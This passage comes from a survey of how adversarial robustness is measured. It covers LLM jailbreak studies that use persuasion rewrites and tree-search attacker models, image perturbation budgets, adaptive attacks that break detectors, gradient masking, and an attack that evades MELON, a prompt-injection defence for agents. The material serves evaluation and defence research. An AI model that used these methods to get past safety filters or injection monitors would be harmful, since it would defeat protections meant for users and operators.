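*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared old jailbreak templates with attacks written afresh for each request. The study, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), was published in June 2026 and later extended. It tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, without access to their weights. An uncensored open model acted as the attacker, and an attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models,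 each from a different company, found the reply harmful.

The fixed templates hid a request by encoding it, splitting it up or wrapping it in a standard role-play. In the persuasion attack, the attacker model reworded each request once to make it sound justified. In the tree search, it wrote several versions, kept the promising ones and rewrote them based on the replies, for up to three rounds.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
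|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates, share of attempts | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Persuasion, share of requests | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Tree search, share of requests | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasion, empty replies left out | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Tree search, empty replies left out | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

A tester who had used only the templates would have judged Opus 4.8 almost unbreakable. The comparison somewhat favors the tree search, because the template rates are per attempt, with six attempts per request, while the tree search had several prompts for each request. But even if all 80 template successes against Opus 4.8 were on different requests, the templates would have succeeded on only 1.0% of requests, about an eighth of the tree search's rate.

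Adapting to the replies explains only part of this gap. About half of the tree search's apparent successes against the two Fable models came in its first round, before the attacker had many replies to learn from. Persuasion, which uses no replies, did almost as well as the tree search against Fable 5.1. The templates seem to have failed mainly because they were old and well known, and developers had time to train against them. A fixed list of freshly written persuasive prompts would have exposed Fable 5.1's weakness, at least until its developers trained on that list too.

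A model can also score well because it often returns nothing, since an empty reply can't be harmful. Across the persuasion and tree-search attacks, Opus 4.8 returned some text for 91.0% of prompts, Fable 5.1 for 76.4% and Fable 5 for 56.1%. With empty replies excluded, the tree search broke Fable 5 almost as often as Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under this attack was mostly a tendency not to answer, though the models answered different prompts, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair. Not answering still protects people, but the finding matters most to operators who expect a later version to answer more readily, because they may lose that protection. Under persuasion, Fable 5 remained far more robust than the other two models even among the prompts it answered.

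The absolute rates are less certain than the pattern. The judges saw only replies that an automatic scorer had flagged, so they couldn't catch harmful replies that the scorer missed. No one checked the results by hand on a large scale, and the tests left out the filters that a company may add around its model. All the attacks were text prompts, so the study gives no success rate for altered images or sound, which an attacker can search differently and often more easily.

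### Tests of consistency

Testing whether a model gets the same easy task right every time is stricter than testing it once, but less strict than testing it against a determined attacker. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and 58% include an image. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

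The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, 16 correct answers in a row. For a family in which the model answered variant j correctly c_j times out of six, the score is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

This standard is severe because one mistake in the 24 answers to a family lowers that family's score from 1 to one third. The five best models averaged 86%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%.

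Here too, the errors were far from independent. A model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 independent answers all right only about 60% of the time. The leading models did better because they tended to fail on the same questions every time. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all four tries for 97.5% of the questions and on at least one for 97.9%, so almost none of its failures were due to chance. This consistency helps ordinary users, because most questions work reliably, but it also helps attackers, who can reuse the questions the model always gets wrong.

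A failure on one variant was only a weak sign that the model would fail on the others. Small edits that didn't change a question's difficulty for people could therefore turn a success into a failure, even though nobody had searched for edits that would harm the model under test. The same edit often caused many models to fail. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant and rarely on the other three. The nine best models did worse on question families with images, where they scored 64% to 89%, than on text families, where they scored 83% to 97%.

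These percentages don't represent everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Human volunteers got 91% right on a single try at one question from each family, and no one measured how consistent they were.

In terms of the two definitions, a consistency test replaces the attacker's huge range of allowed changes with a few variants written in advance. More variants can only lower the score, so a poor result is a warning about worst-case risk and a good one offers limited comfort. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a different middle way, in which a model fails on an image only if more than a fraction ρ of all allowed changes mislead it:

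$$R_\rho = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\Pr_{\delta}\big[\text{the model is wrong on } x+\delta\big] > \rho\Big]$$

They argue that full worst-case training is too conservative, because it may sacrifice ordinary accuracy to guard against a few rare changes. With ρ at 1%, a model passes on an image if it withstands 99% of the changes. That standard is sensible for dust and noise, which occur at random, but it is weak against an attacker who searches for failures, because 1% of all the images within 8 steps of a photograph is still an enormous number.

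### The case for averages

Average-case scores are still the right measure for accidents and for the mistakes ordinary customers run into, because the operator needs to know how many failures to expect. That number is the failure rate times the number of uses. If a model misreads 2% of the 10,000 scanned forms it receives each day, staff will have about 200 wrong entries to find. The operator can't work out from the worst-case risk how many people to hire for this. An operator who considered only that risk might even choose a model that makes more everyday errors in order to resist attacks that never happen.

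Fixed tests also make it easier to compare models over time. When the prompts and the judge stay the same, a change in the score probably reflects a change in the model. Adaptive tests lack this advantage because testers have to keep improving the attacker. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two models because the old attacker was no longer the strongest available. He is therefore more confident in the direction of the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 than in its size. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model would resolve this uncertainty, but it would mean doing part of the work twice.

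Once good models all score close to 100%, a fixed test can no longer separate them. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes two models that scored 91.3% and 90.4% on one set of science questions but differed by more than 20 points on a harder set. The paper suggests choosing questions that a given model gets right about half the time, because these reveal the most about its ability. For security, the rare questions that the model gets wrong matter more.

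A high-stakes deployment therefore needs both average-case and worst-case tests, since a car has to cope with fog as well as vandals. Neither result can replace the other; for instance, a 99% refusal rate on an average-case test doesn't show that attackers will fail 99% of the time.

### Why the attacker needs limits

Uesato and colleagues require ε to be small enough that the right answer stays the same. This addresses a common objection to worst-case testing, that an attacker with no limits always wins, so every model would fail the test and it would reveal nothing. If ε were 255, for example, the attacker could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat. A perfect model would answer "cat", and the formula would count this as a failure because y is still "dog".

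One could instead judge the model by whether its answer matches what the altered image shows. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) distinguishes this standard from the usual one, which requires the model to answer correctly on the original image and give the same answer throughout the allowed range of alterations. A perfect model would pass under this standard, but someone has to know the right answer for every altered image. An unlimited attacker would also still be a poor test. Any real model makes a mistake somewhere, and an attacker who may use any image and search forever will find it. A model that errs on one image in a billion would therefore get the same result as one that errs on every second image.

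Security engineers have long dealt with this by assuming that the attacker they test against has limited resources. Trying every possible key would eventually open an ordinary encrypted file, but people still trust the encryption because no one has the time. Mądry and colleagues draw the same parallel with cryptography when they limit the attacker's computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) separates what is possible from what is feasible, and argues that a vulnerability matters in practice only relative to what attackers can realistically spend and hope to gain.

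The objection is a good reason to report every worst-case figure with the limits placed on the attacker. A failure rate of 12% means little unless the tester adds, for example, that the attacker could shift each colour value by at most 8 steps and send at most 1,000 queries. But these limits can also make a weak model look strong, because the tester chooses them and a real attacker doesn't have to respect them.

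## Perturbation strength as the attacker's choice

An attacker editing an image file can change a colour value by 9 steps, or by 200, as easily as by the 8 that many tests allow. Yet robustness scores usually describe a model at only one or two fixed maximum perturbation strengths. To judge how useful such a score is, an operator needs to know how the model performs at other strengths and what, if anything, would stop an attacker from using them.

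### Where the fixed budget comes from

Fixed perturbation budgets began as a way to make scoring easy, since a small enough change leaves the right answer the same. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) recount that their co-author Ian Goodfellow and two other researchers had earlier proposed small perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. The three hoped that solutions would carry over to other attacks. By 2018 the best solutions involved training models directly on the toy problem, and these models seemed no safer against other kinds of change.

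The exact size of the perturbation budget has even less to do with attackers. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for image classifiers, criticizes other benchmarks for setting their budgets arbitrarily. Studies of multimodal models have allowed shifts of 1, 4, 8 and 16 steps, and one that attacked a driving model in a simulator allowed about 25.

An attacker who doctors a scanned invoice so that the system reads a higher sum would naturally try a perturbation of 16/255 if 8/255 fails, and then 32/255. At some point a clerk may notice the change, or it may spoil the part of the invoice that has to stay legible. These limits depend on the deployment, and there is no reason to expect them to fall at 8/255. The attacker can go much further if no clerk ever sees the invoice. But if the attacker has to print it and a scanner blurs away faint changes, 8/255 may be too weak to work at all.

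### The robustness curve

A score at one budget is a single point on a longer line. To draw the whole line, start with one image x and ask how small a change would be enough. The smallest successful perturbation has the size

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\delta\|_\infty : \text{the model fails on } x+\delta\}$$

An image that the model already misreads has an ε* of 0. The robustness curve plots, for each budget ε, the share of images that the model still gets right:

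$$A(\varepsilon)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\varepsilon^*(x)>\varepsilon\big]$$

At ε = 0 the curve shows ordinary accuracy. As ε grows, the curve can only stay level or fall, because an attacker with a larger budget can still use a smaller change. Captions get graded scores instead of a pass or fail, so their curve shows the average score under attack.

Suppose two models read the same five photos. Model A fails on them at perturbation strengths of 1/255, 2/255, 3/255, 20/255 and 40/255, and model B fails at 6/255, 6/255, 7/255, 7/255 and 7/255. A tester with a budget of 4/255 finds that A gets two photos right and B gets all five. A tester with a budget of 8/255 finds that A still gets two right and B gets none. Both tests are correct, but the first tester would recommend B and the second would recommend A.

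Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call this plot the security evaluation curve and make the same point with two hypothetical classifiers. The one that is more accurate without an attack becomes less accurate than the other as the attack grows stronger. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also plots results over all budgets, because scores at a few chosen budgets may not reflect a model's whole behaviour.

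*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends that a report with room for only one number give the mean or median size of the change needed to make the model fail. This avoids choosing a budget, but it doesn't show how small a change is enough for the most vulnerable images. An insurance claimant with fifty photos to choose from would use the one that is easiest to attack. If 95% of such photos withstand a change of 2 steps, and failures are independent, the chance that the model fails on at least one of the fifty is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, even if the median is 10 or 20 steps.

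Nobody can measure ε* exactly, either. A search finds some perturbation that works, but a smaller one may exist, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) gives an idea of the possible error. On a classifier of handwritten digits trained to resist attack, an established attack needed a median change of 3.24, measured by its overall size across the image. A better search needed only 1.15 on the same classifier, almost two thirds less.

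### Strength and effort are separate

The attacker therefore chooses both the perturbation strength and the attack effort, meaning the steps, queries, computation and skill that go into the search. Malik and colleagues' attacks on LLaVA's captions show the effects of both. Besides the ordinary CLIP encoder, they tested encoders trained on attacked images. FARE is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on such images with a perturbation budget of 4/255, while AdvXLCLIP-H was trained this way from the start on a far larger collection of images. Each score below comes from 500 photographs, and higher is better.

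| Vision encoder | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, thorough search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| FARE | 108.7 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.7 | 109.7 | 87.8 | 57.2 |

FARE keeps 62% of its clean score in the second column of results and 16% in the last. Someone selling a system built on it could truthfully quote either figure. The score at 8/255 also depends more on how thorough the search is than on the perturbation strength. Doubling the strength from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers FARE's score by 19 points, and the more thorough search at 8/255 lowers it by another 31.

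CLIP loses most of its score at perturbation strengths below the first budget in the table. In separate experiments where Malik and colleagues retrained the whole language model instead of a small set of added weights, CLIP's score fell from 126.5 to 20.6 at 2/255. A test at 8/255 alone would show the collapse, but not that a quarter of that strength is nearly enough to cause it.

AdvXLCLIP-H has the opposite pattern. It loses 13 points up to 4/255 and another 22 between 4/255 and 8/255. An operator who extrapolated from the first drop would overestimate the model's robustness at 8/255. The table gives no caption scores beyond that strength.

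The separate experiments also allow a direct comparison of the two dials, because they cover three budgets with both searches. For FARE, whose score on unaltered photos was about 117 or 118, the results were:

| Search | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 69.6 | 61.1 | 46.7 |
| Thorough | 54.5 | 35.1 | 18.0 |

The thorough search does more damage at 4/255 than the simple one at 8/255, and more at 2/255 than the simple one at 4/255. An attacker limited to faint changes can therefore compensate with more computation, and one who is short of time can use a stronger change. The trade-off between strength and computation differs between models. For AdvXL-H, a relative of AdvXLCLIP-H, the thorough search at 4/255 and the simple search at 8/255 did nearly the same damage, with scores of 73.6 and 72.7. A claim such as "robust at 8/255" is therefore incomplete unless it also states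 how thorough the search was.

The curve also depends on the task. At 8/255 under the simple search, AdvXLCLIP-H lost 28% of its caption score but 49% of its accuracy on questions about text in photographs (from 42.3% to 21.6%). The second result is more relevant to a company that processes invoices.

The choice of budget can even decide which model to buy. FARE captions unaltered photos worse than CLIP does, so it pays off only if attacks are common enough. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of this kind, in which a defended classifier beat an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. If a is the loss on unaltered inputs and b the gain under attack, the break-even share of attacks is

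$$q=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

For FARE against CLIP, a is 12.6 points. At 4/255 with the simple search, b is 54.4, so FARE is better on average if more than 19% of the photos are attacks. At 8/255 with the thorough search, b falls to 16.3 and the threshold rises to 44%. This calculation assumes that all bad captions are equally harmful, which is wrong where attackers aim for the most harmful mistakes. Still, two testers with the same data and different attack budgets could give an operator opposite advice. AdvXLCLIP-H avoids this problem on captions because it loses no points on unaltered photos.

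### When a stronger attack does worse

A stronger perturbation doesn't always help the attacker. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) attacked judge models, which score images for quality or safety, by altering images to get better scores than they deserved. At a strength of 8/255, the most effective attack raised the average safety score that a judge built on Qwen2.5-VL gave to a set of unsafe images from 27.9 to 83.3 out of 100.

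Wang and colleagues then varied the perturbation budget in tests of image quality. Above 12/255, the strongest attack gained little more, and two others became less effective. The researchers attribute this to the visible blemishes that larger perturbations can leave, which lower the judge's scores. This is plausible, since an image-quality judge is meant to penalize such flaws. The strongest attack also had little room to improve, because at 8/255 it had already raised the scores on the four scales in this test to between 93 and 97 out of 100.

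The rule that the curve can only fall with a larger budget holds for an attacker who finds the best change available. Real attacks follow a recipe, and the two that declined aimed at a stand-in for the judge's score, such as making the image suggest a wanted text. With more room, a recipe like this can overshoot. An attacker who notices this will make versions at several strengths, try them on a similar model and submit the best one. A tester has to do the same, since a test at 16/255 alone could make the judge look safer than a test at 8/255 would.

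Gilmer and colleagues use the term hardness inversion for cases in which a model appears more robust against a strictly more powerful attacker, and treat it as a sign of an incomplete test. AI-Guardian, a defence for image classifiers, is an example. According to *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023), every plot in one figure of the original paper had points where a larger perturbation budget lowered the attack success rate. The original paper also claimed that attacks stayed below 30% success with a budget twice as large as the whole colour range. With that budget an attacker can replace the picture with a different one, so a working attack should always succeed. An attack designed for the defence later made the classifier output the attacker's chosen label more than 90% of the time, with a budget of a quarter of the colour range, and reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero.

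*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends, as a routine check, increasing the perturbation strength until the attack succeeds every time. If it never does, the attack itself may be faulty. Testing strong perturbations is therefore useful even to an operator who expects only faint changes.

In one experiment, Malik and colleagues tested budgets up to 128/255. They paired altered images with about 1,200 prompts meant to provoke abusive language and counted the toxic replies. LLaVA with CLIP gave 573 at a budget of 16/255, 503 at 64/255 and 541 at 128/255. With FARE it gave 274, 299 and 626. A test at 16/255 alone would suggest that FARE halves the number of toxic replies, but at 128/255 it does worse than no defence. CLIP's lower counts at the larger budgets are another hardness inversion, since the image that drew 573 toxic replies was also allowed at those budgets. Correcting for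 this would raise CLIP's count at 128/255 to at least 573, which is still below FARE's 626. With AdvXLCLIP-L, a smaller version of the best encoder in the caption test, the count stayed between 217 and 272.

### Changes that ε doesn't measure

The largest shift in any colour value is a suitable measure of perturbation strength when an attack spreads faint changes over a whole image. It is nearly meaningless for other attacks, so a tester needs a different scale for those.

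A printed patch can give the pixels it covers any colour, so ε may be 255 whatever the patch's size. Its strength is better measured by area. In an image of 336 by 336 pixels, a patch of 34 by 34 covers about 1%. Outdoors, the same patch covers a quarter as many pixels from twice as far away. So a tester has to report the patch's physical size, the range of distances, and where the attacker may put it.

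For text in a scene, the natural measures of perturbation strength are letter height relative to the image and contrast with the background. In the hospital experiment with hidden instructions, contrast mattered much more for the two Claude models than for GPT-4o, a difference that a test at only one contrast level would have missed.

The strength of an added sound is its loudness relative to the recording, in decibels:

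$$20\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{rms}(x)}{\mathrm{rms}(\delta)}$$

Here x is the recording, δ is the added sound, and rms is the root mean square, a kind of average size of the numbers in the waveform. An added sound with a tenth of the recording's amplitude is 20 decibels quieter, and one with a hundredth is 40 decibels quieter. Whether anyone becomes suspicious depends on more than loudness. Gilmer and colleagues compare two earlier attacks on speech systems. One uses an altered recording that is 99% similar to the clean one, and the other uses a burst of noise that people can't understand but a device recognizes as a command. They write that the surroundings determine which would bother a listener more.

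Even for ordinary images, the usual measures of perturbation size poorly match what people can see. Shifting a photo sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, yet for most photos it counts as a large change by these measures. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a perturbation that follows the smooth and rough areas of the original picture. In one example, the perturbation was larger overall than a standard attack's but still invisible under magnification.

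A model can also withstand attacks that are limited by one measure of perturbation strength but fail when a different measure is used. Gilmer and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier by Mądry and colleagues that had withstood many attacks within a set limit on pixel changes. When an attack could change the background freely but not the digit, the classifier misclassified every image. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the model, drew a line across the image at a random angle and typically took six tries to cause an error. People could still read the digits in both cases.

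Malik and colleagues found a similar weakness in encoders for multimodal models. As artificial fog went from the mildest level to the most severe, the caption score fell by 84% with FARE and by 14% with CLIP. For a loss of contrast, the drops were 94% and 31%. They did not search for the most damaging fog, so these results describe accidental corruption, but an attacker who can edit the file can also lower the image's contrast.

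*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) describes how to build a scale of sizes for any kind of change to an image. The smallest size barely harms a model trained to resist that change. The largest either reduces such a model's accuracy to below 25% or makes the images confusing to people. For one type of stripy noise, the scale ran from 6.25 to 3,200 in its own units, doubling at each step. Those numbers have no meaning outside that test, but the end points do because they are defined by the change's effect on models and people.

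### Who looks at the input

One argument for assuming a small perturbation budget is that people can notice large changes. A shift of 64 steps usually leaves coloured speckle across a photograph, and a person who saw it would probably reject the picture. A small budget would then be a reasonable approximation of what an attacker can use without being noticed, even if the exact number is arbitrary.

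The argument assumes that someone is looking. Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real product or service whose attacker would need a change that nobody could tell from the original, and found no compelling example. They sorted attacks by what the attacker has to preserve:

| What the attacker has to preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact look of an original that the attacker didn't choose | None found |
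| The content of such an original | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| An unsuspicious appearance | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| A payload | A spam advertisement, or malicious software that still runs |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone with face recognition |

In each case, the people who see the input limit how strong the perturbation can be. Viewers of the pirated boxing match are on the attacker's side and put up with odd cropping or a thick border. Nobody else sees the input that the thief gives the phone, so no viewer limits how strong that perturbation can be.

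Multimodal models have the same range of audiences. The judges that Wang and colleagues attacked can rank image generators on public leaderboards or filter unsafe pictures automatically, and their decisions can take effect without anyone looking at the image. A visible blemish then hinders the attack only if the judge itself penalizes it. A user who attacks a chatbot to get abusive text doesn't mind seeing a ruined image, so the toxic replies at a perturbation strength of 128/255 are a realistic result. Many people may see a sticker on a road sign, but few would know what it was for or have any way to warn the cars.

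Subtlety helps an attacker when a person checks the input and can stop the action, but that person can rarely compare the image with an untouched original. A doctor reading a scan has usually not seen another version of it, so the altered scan only has to look normal. If the hospital keeps the scanner's own file, a computer can compare the two and detect a change of a single step in a pixel's value, so making the change invisible to people no longer helps. An attacker may come closest to needing an invisible change when altering a scan that a doctor has already seen and will look at again. Gilmer and colleagues point out that what people notice also depends on how much time they have and whether they have a reason to look for differences.

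The attacker's choice can be written as a small calculation. Let f(ε) be the chance that a change of strength ε fools the model, and d(ε) the chance that someone notices it in time. If the two are independent, the attacker wants the strength that maximises

$$f(\varepsilon)\,\big(1-d(\varepsilon)\big)$$

Suppose changes of 4, 8 and 32 steps fool a model 40%, 60% and 90% of the time, and a clerk notices them 0%, 5% and 60% of the time. The attacker then succeeds in 40%, 57% and 36% of attempts, so 8 steps is the best choice. If the company removes the clerk, the best choice becomes 32 steps and the success rate rises to 90%, even though the model is unchanged. A robustness score at 8/255 is then no longer informative.

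The same reasoning casts doubt on tests with small perturbation budgets. Attackers who needn't be subtle may not use perturbations at all. Papers often give the example of a doctored stop sign, and Gilmer and colleagues reply that someone who wants cars to crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it over. Either attack requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. They conclude that greater robustness to small changes has no clear relationship to security when the attacker's limits are unknown.

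This argument is convincing for a stop sign, because the attacker only needs the car to miss the sign, and a car has to cope with missing signs anyway. It is weaker when the attacker wants one particular output. Knocking something over won't make a payment system read a chosen sum, though forging the printed figure might. Goodfellow also disagreed with his co-authors' claim that a model with more errors overall should be easier to attack. He thought that for security it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeat and transfer to other models. Errors caused by small perturbations often have all these properties.

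Small-budget tests are also more informative when a model fails them than when it passes. A model that fails at 4/255 will fail at every larger budget too, because the attacker can still use the same image, but a model that passes at 4/255 may fail at 5/255.

The attacker at the far left of the curve changes nothing, submitting ordinary inputs and waiting for the model to make a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Reviewers have no alteration to detect, and every model with a nonzero error rate is vulnerable. A defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered images, as FARE does for captions, makes this attack easier.

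## Attackers who adapt to the defence

Attackers can choose how to search for an alteration to an image as well as how strong to make it, and the best search method depends on how the model is defended. Suppose a bank installs a detector that rejects doctored invoices. An attacker who keeps sending the old doctored invoices will now fail, but one who learns how the detector works can search for an invoice that fools both the detector and the model, and may need a change hardly larger than before. Researchers have often reported success after testing a defence against attacks that were not designed for it, and others have then broken the defence by adapting their attacks to it.

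### What makes an attack adaptive

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified. The attacker uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. If the defender modifies the defence, the old attack is no longer adaptive and the tester has to design a new one.

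An adaptive attack does not need a stronger search algorithm than an ordinary one. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used the same algorithm for two attacks on classifiers of handwritten digits. They first attacked an unprotected classifier, as someone unaware of any defence would, and a classifier retrained to recognise altered images flagged 98.5% of the results. They then attacked the retrained classifier directly and succeeded every time. This required changes that were only about 10% larger on average, measured across the whole image.

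Access to a model's weights is neither sufficient nor necessary for an adaptive attack. A tester may have all the weights and still run a standard attack that ignores the defence. Carlini and Wagner considered an attacker who knows what kind of detector is in place and how its developers trained it, but can't see its parameters. This attacker adapts by training a similar detector and using it for a transfer attack. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests nine defences against adaptive attackers who lack full access to the model.

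Luck can also get an attacker past a defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested MELON, which protects text-reading AI agents from instructions hidden in the documents they read. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions. An automated search given no information about MELON succeeded in 76% of cases because it happened to find inputs that the comparison missed. Given full details of MELON, the search succeeded in 95%. Only the second attack was adaptive, and a tester who stopped after the first would have underestimated the danger.

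### Kerckhoffs's principle and the order of moves

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Security engineers still follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that an attacker knows a system's design. Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, so that their tests measure the defence rather than the attacker's limitations.

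The principle rests on practical experience. Employees change jobs, suppliers publish papers about their products, and attackers can learn a lot by sending inputs and watching what happens. A company can replace a leaked key in minutes but may need months to redesign a leaked detector. Secrecy can still help. In MELON's case it lowered the attacker's success rate by 19 percentage points, but the attacker still succeeded three times out of four. Athalye and colleagues would let a defender keep some things secret, such as the model's weights, but they argue that a convincing threat model must at least assume the attacker knows the architecture and training method and can send inputs to the model.

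The attacker also has the advantage of moving last. Imagine two defences and two attacks with these success rates for the attacker:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 0% | 90% |
| Defence B | 90% | 0% |

If the attacker has to commit first, the defender picks whichever defence stops the attack, and the success rate is 0%. If the defender commits first, the attacker picks the other attack and succeeds 90% of the time. In general, with S(d, a) as the success rate of attack a against defence d,

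$$\max_a \min_d S(d,a)\ \le\ \min_d \max_a S(d,a)$$

The left side is the result when the defender moves last, and the right side is the result when the attacker does. A static test resembles the left side because the developers can study the list of attacks before they build the defence. Deployment resembles the right side because the attacker can study the detector after the bank installs it.

The defender in this example could choose between A and B at random for every input, which would limit either attack's success rate to 45%. Some real defences add randomness for a similar reason. Randomness helps less if the attacker can find a single input that beats both A and B. The defender can also update the defence after an attack, but the attacker can then adapt to each update.

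Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, state the problem with fixed attacks as an informal theorem: for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They therefore regard testing against earlier attacks as only a useful sanity check. Athalye and colleagues describe a related asymmetry, in which an attacker needs only one way through while a defender has to show that there is none.

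### The record from 2017 to 2020

Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting altered images, which other researchers had proposed in seven papers over about a year. Six were much less effective than believed against a strong general attack that was not designed to evade the detectors. Attacks designed for each detector defeated all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two added substantial robustness only on simple datasets.

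A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted defences that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model but offered no mathematical proof. They broke six completely and one partially. The two that held up as well as claimed both used adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images generated during training.

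According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences that their own developers had tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly 100% by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them, in most cases lowering accuracy to that of an undefended model. The developers of 12 of the 13 defences confirmed the results.

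The original testers had tried to adapt, but many had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence or given the search a poor goal. One defence had a separate detector for each type of object. If the classifier labelled a picture a truck, the system rejected it unless the truck detector confirmed the label. The original testers tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong answers at once, although an attacker has to fool only one. Tramèr and colleagues, who had at first expected this defence to hold, targeted one wrong answer at a time, and accuracy under attack at 8/255 fell from 30% to 11%.

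These counts don't give the failure rate of all defences. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and researchers may prefer to attack defences they expect to break. The 2018 study is less open to this criticism because it covered every defence of its kind at one conference. The record is still bad enough that a new defence needs strong evidence, particularly if it resembles one that has already failed.

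### Gradient masking

Seven of the nine defences in the 2018 study relied on gradient masking. A defence masks the gradient if it makes the gradient useless to PGD and similar attacks without removing the inputs that fool the model. The attacks then fail to find those inputs, and the tester wrongly concludes that none exist.

A defence can deprive an attacker of a useful gradient in several ways. Rounding colour values removes the gradient, because a tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded result the same. Randomly altering each image makes the gradient from one run a poor guide to the next. A very long chain of calculations can make the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. Developers may cause these effects unintentionally and believe they have made the model more robust.

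Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each colour value with a row of on-off switches, with more switched on for brighter values. Buckman and colleagues, who proposed it, designed an attack for it that left the classifier with 50% accuracy on small colour photos at 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% by using a smooth approximation of the switches to calculate the gradient, while leaving the actual defence in place. Buckman and colleagues had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack lowered this to 30%, which was worse than adversarial training without the encoding. The attack used in training was probably too weak to teach the model much about resisting a stronger one.

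An attacker can average the gradient over many runs of a defence that uses randomness. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" proposed one such defence, which randomly resized and padded every image. The paper dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, and its own strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues carried out the attack that the paper had dismissed and reduced accuracy to zero.

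### The multi-scale ensemble

One defence shows how convincing gradient masking can look. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a classifier that processes several versions of each photo at once, from 32 pixels across down to 4, all with random noise, small shifts and slight colour changes. It also collects predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car often leaves earlier layers still predicting dog. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions so that one overconfident layer can't decide the result.

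Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the classifier with AutoAttack, a standard package of automated attacks, at 8/255. It correctly classified about 72% of attacked photos from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos in ten categories, and about 48% from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. These results matched or exceeded those of leading defences, even though the model had no adversarial training. When the researchers altered images to make the model classify them as a particular object, the changes often looked like that object to people too. Earlier researchers had observed this in robust models, so it seemed a good sign. One reason for doubt was that *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had found that a combination of weak defences resisted adaptive attacks little better than its parts did alone.

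In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the classifier with the published code and attacked it at 8/255. The table gives the share of photos it still classified correctly.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
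| PGD computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further improvements | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| The better of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The starting figure for CIFAR-10 is lower than 72% because the original paper used larger models and longer training, and those models weren't public. Each result comes from 100 photos and ten runs and could be off by a few points.

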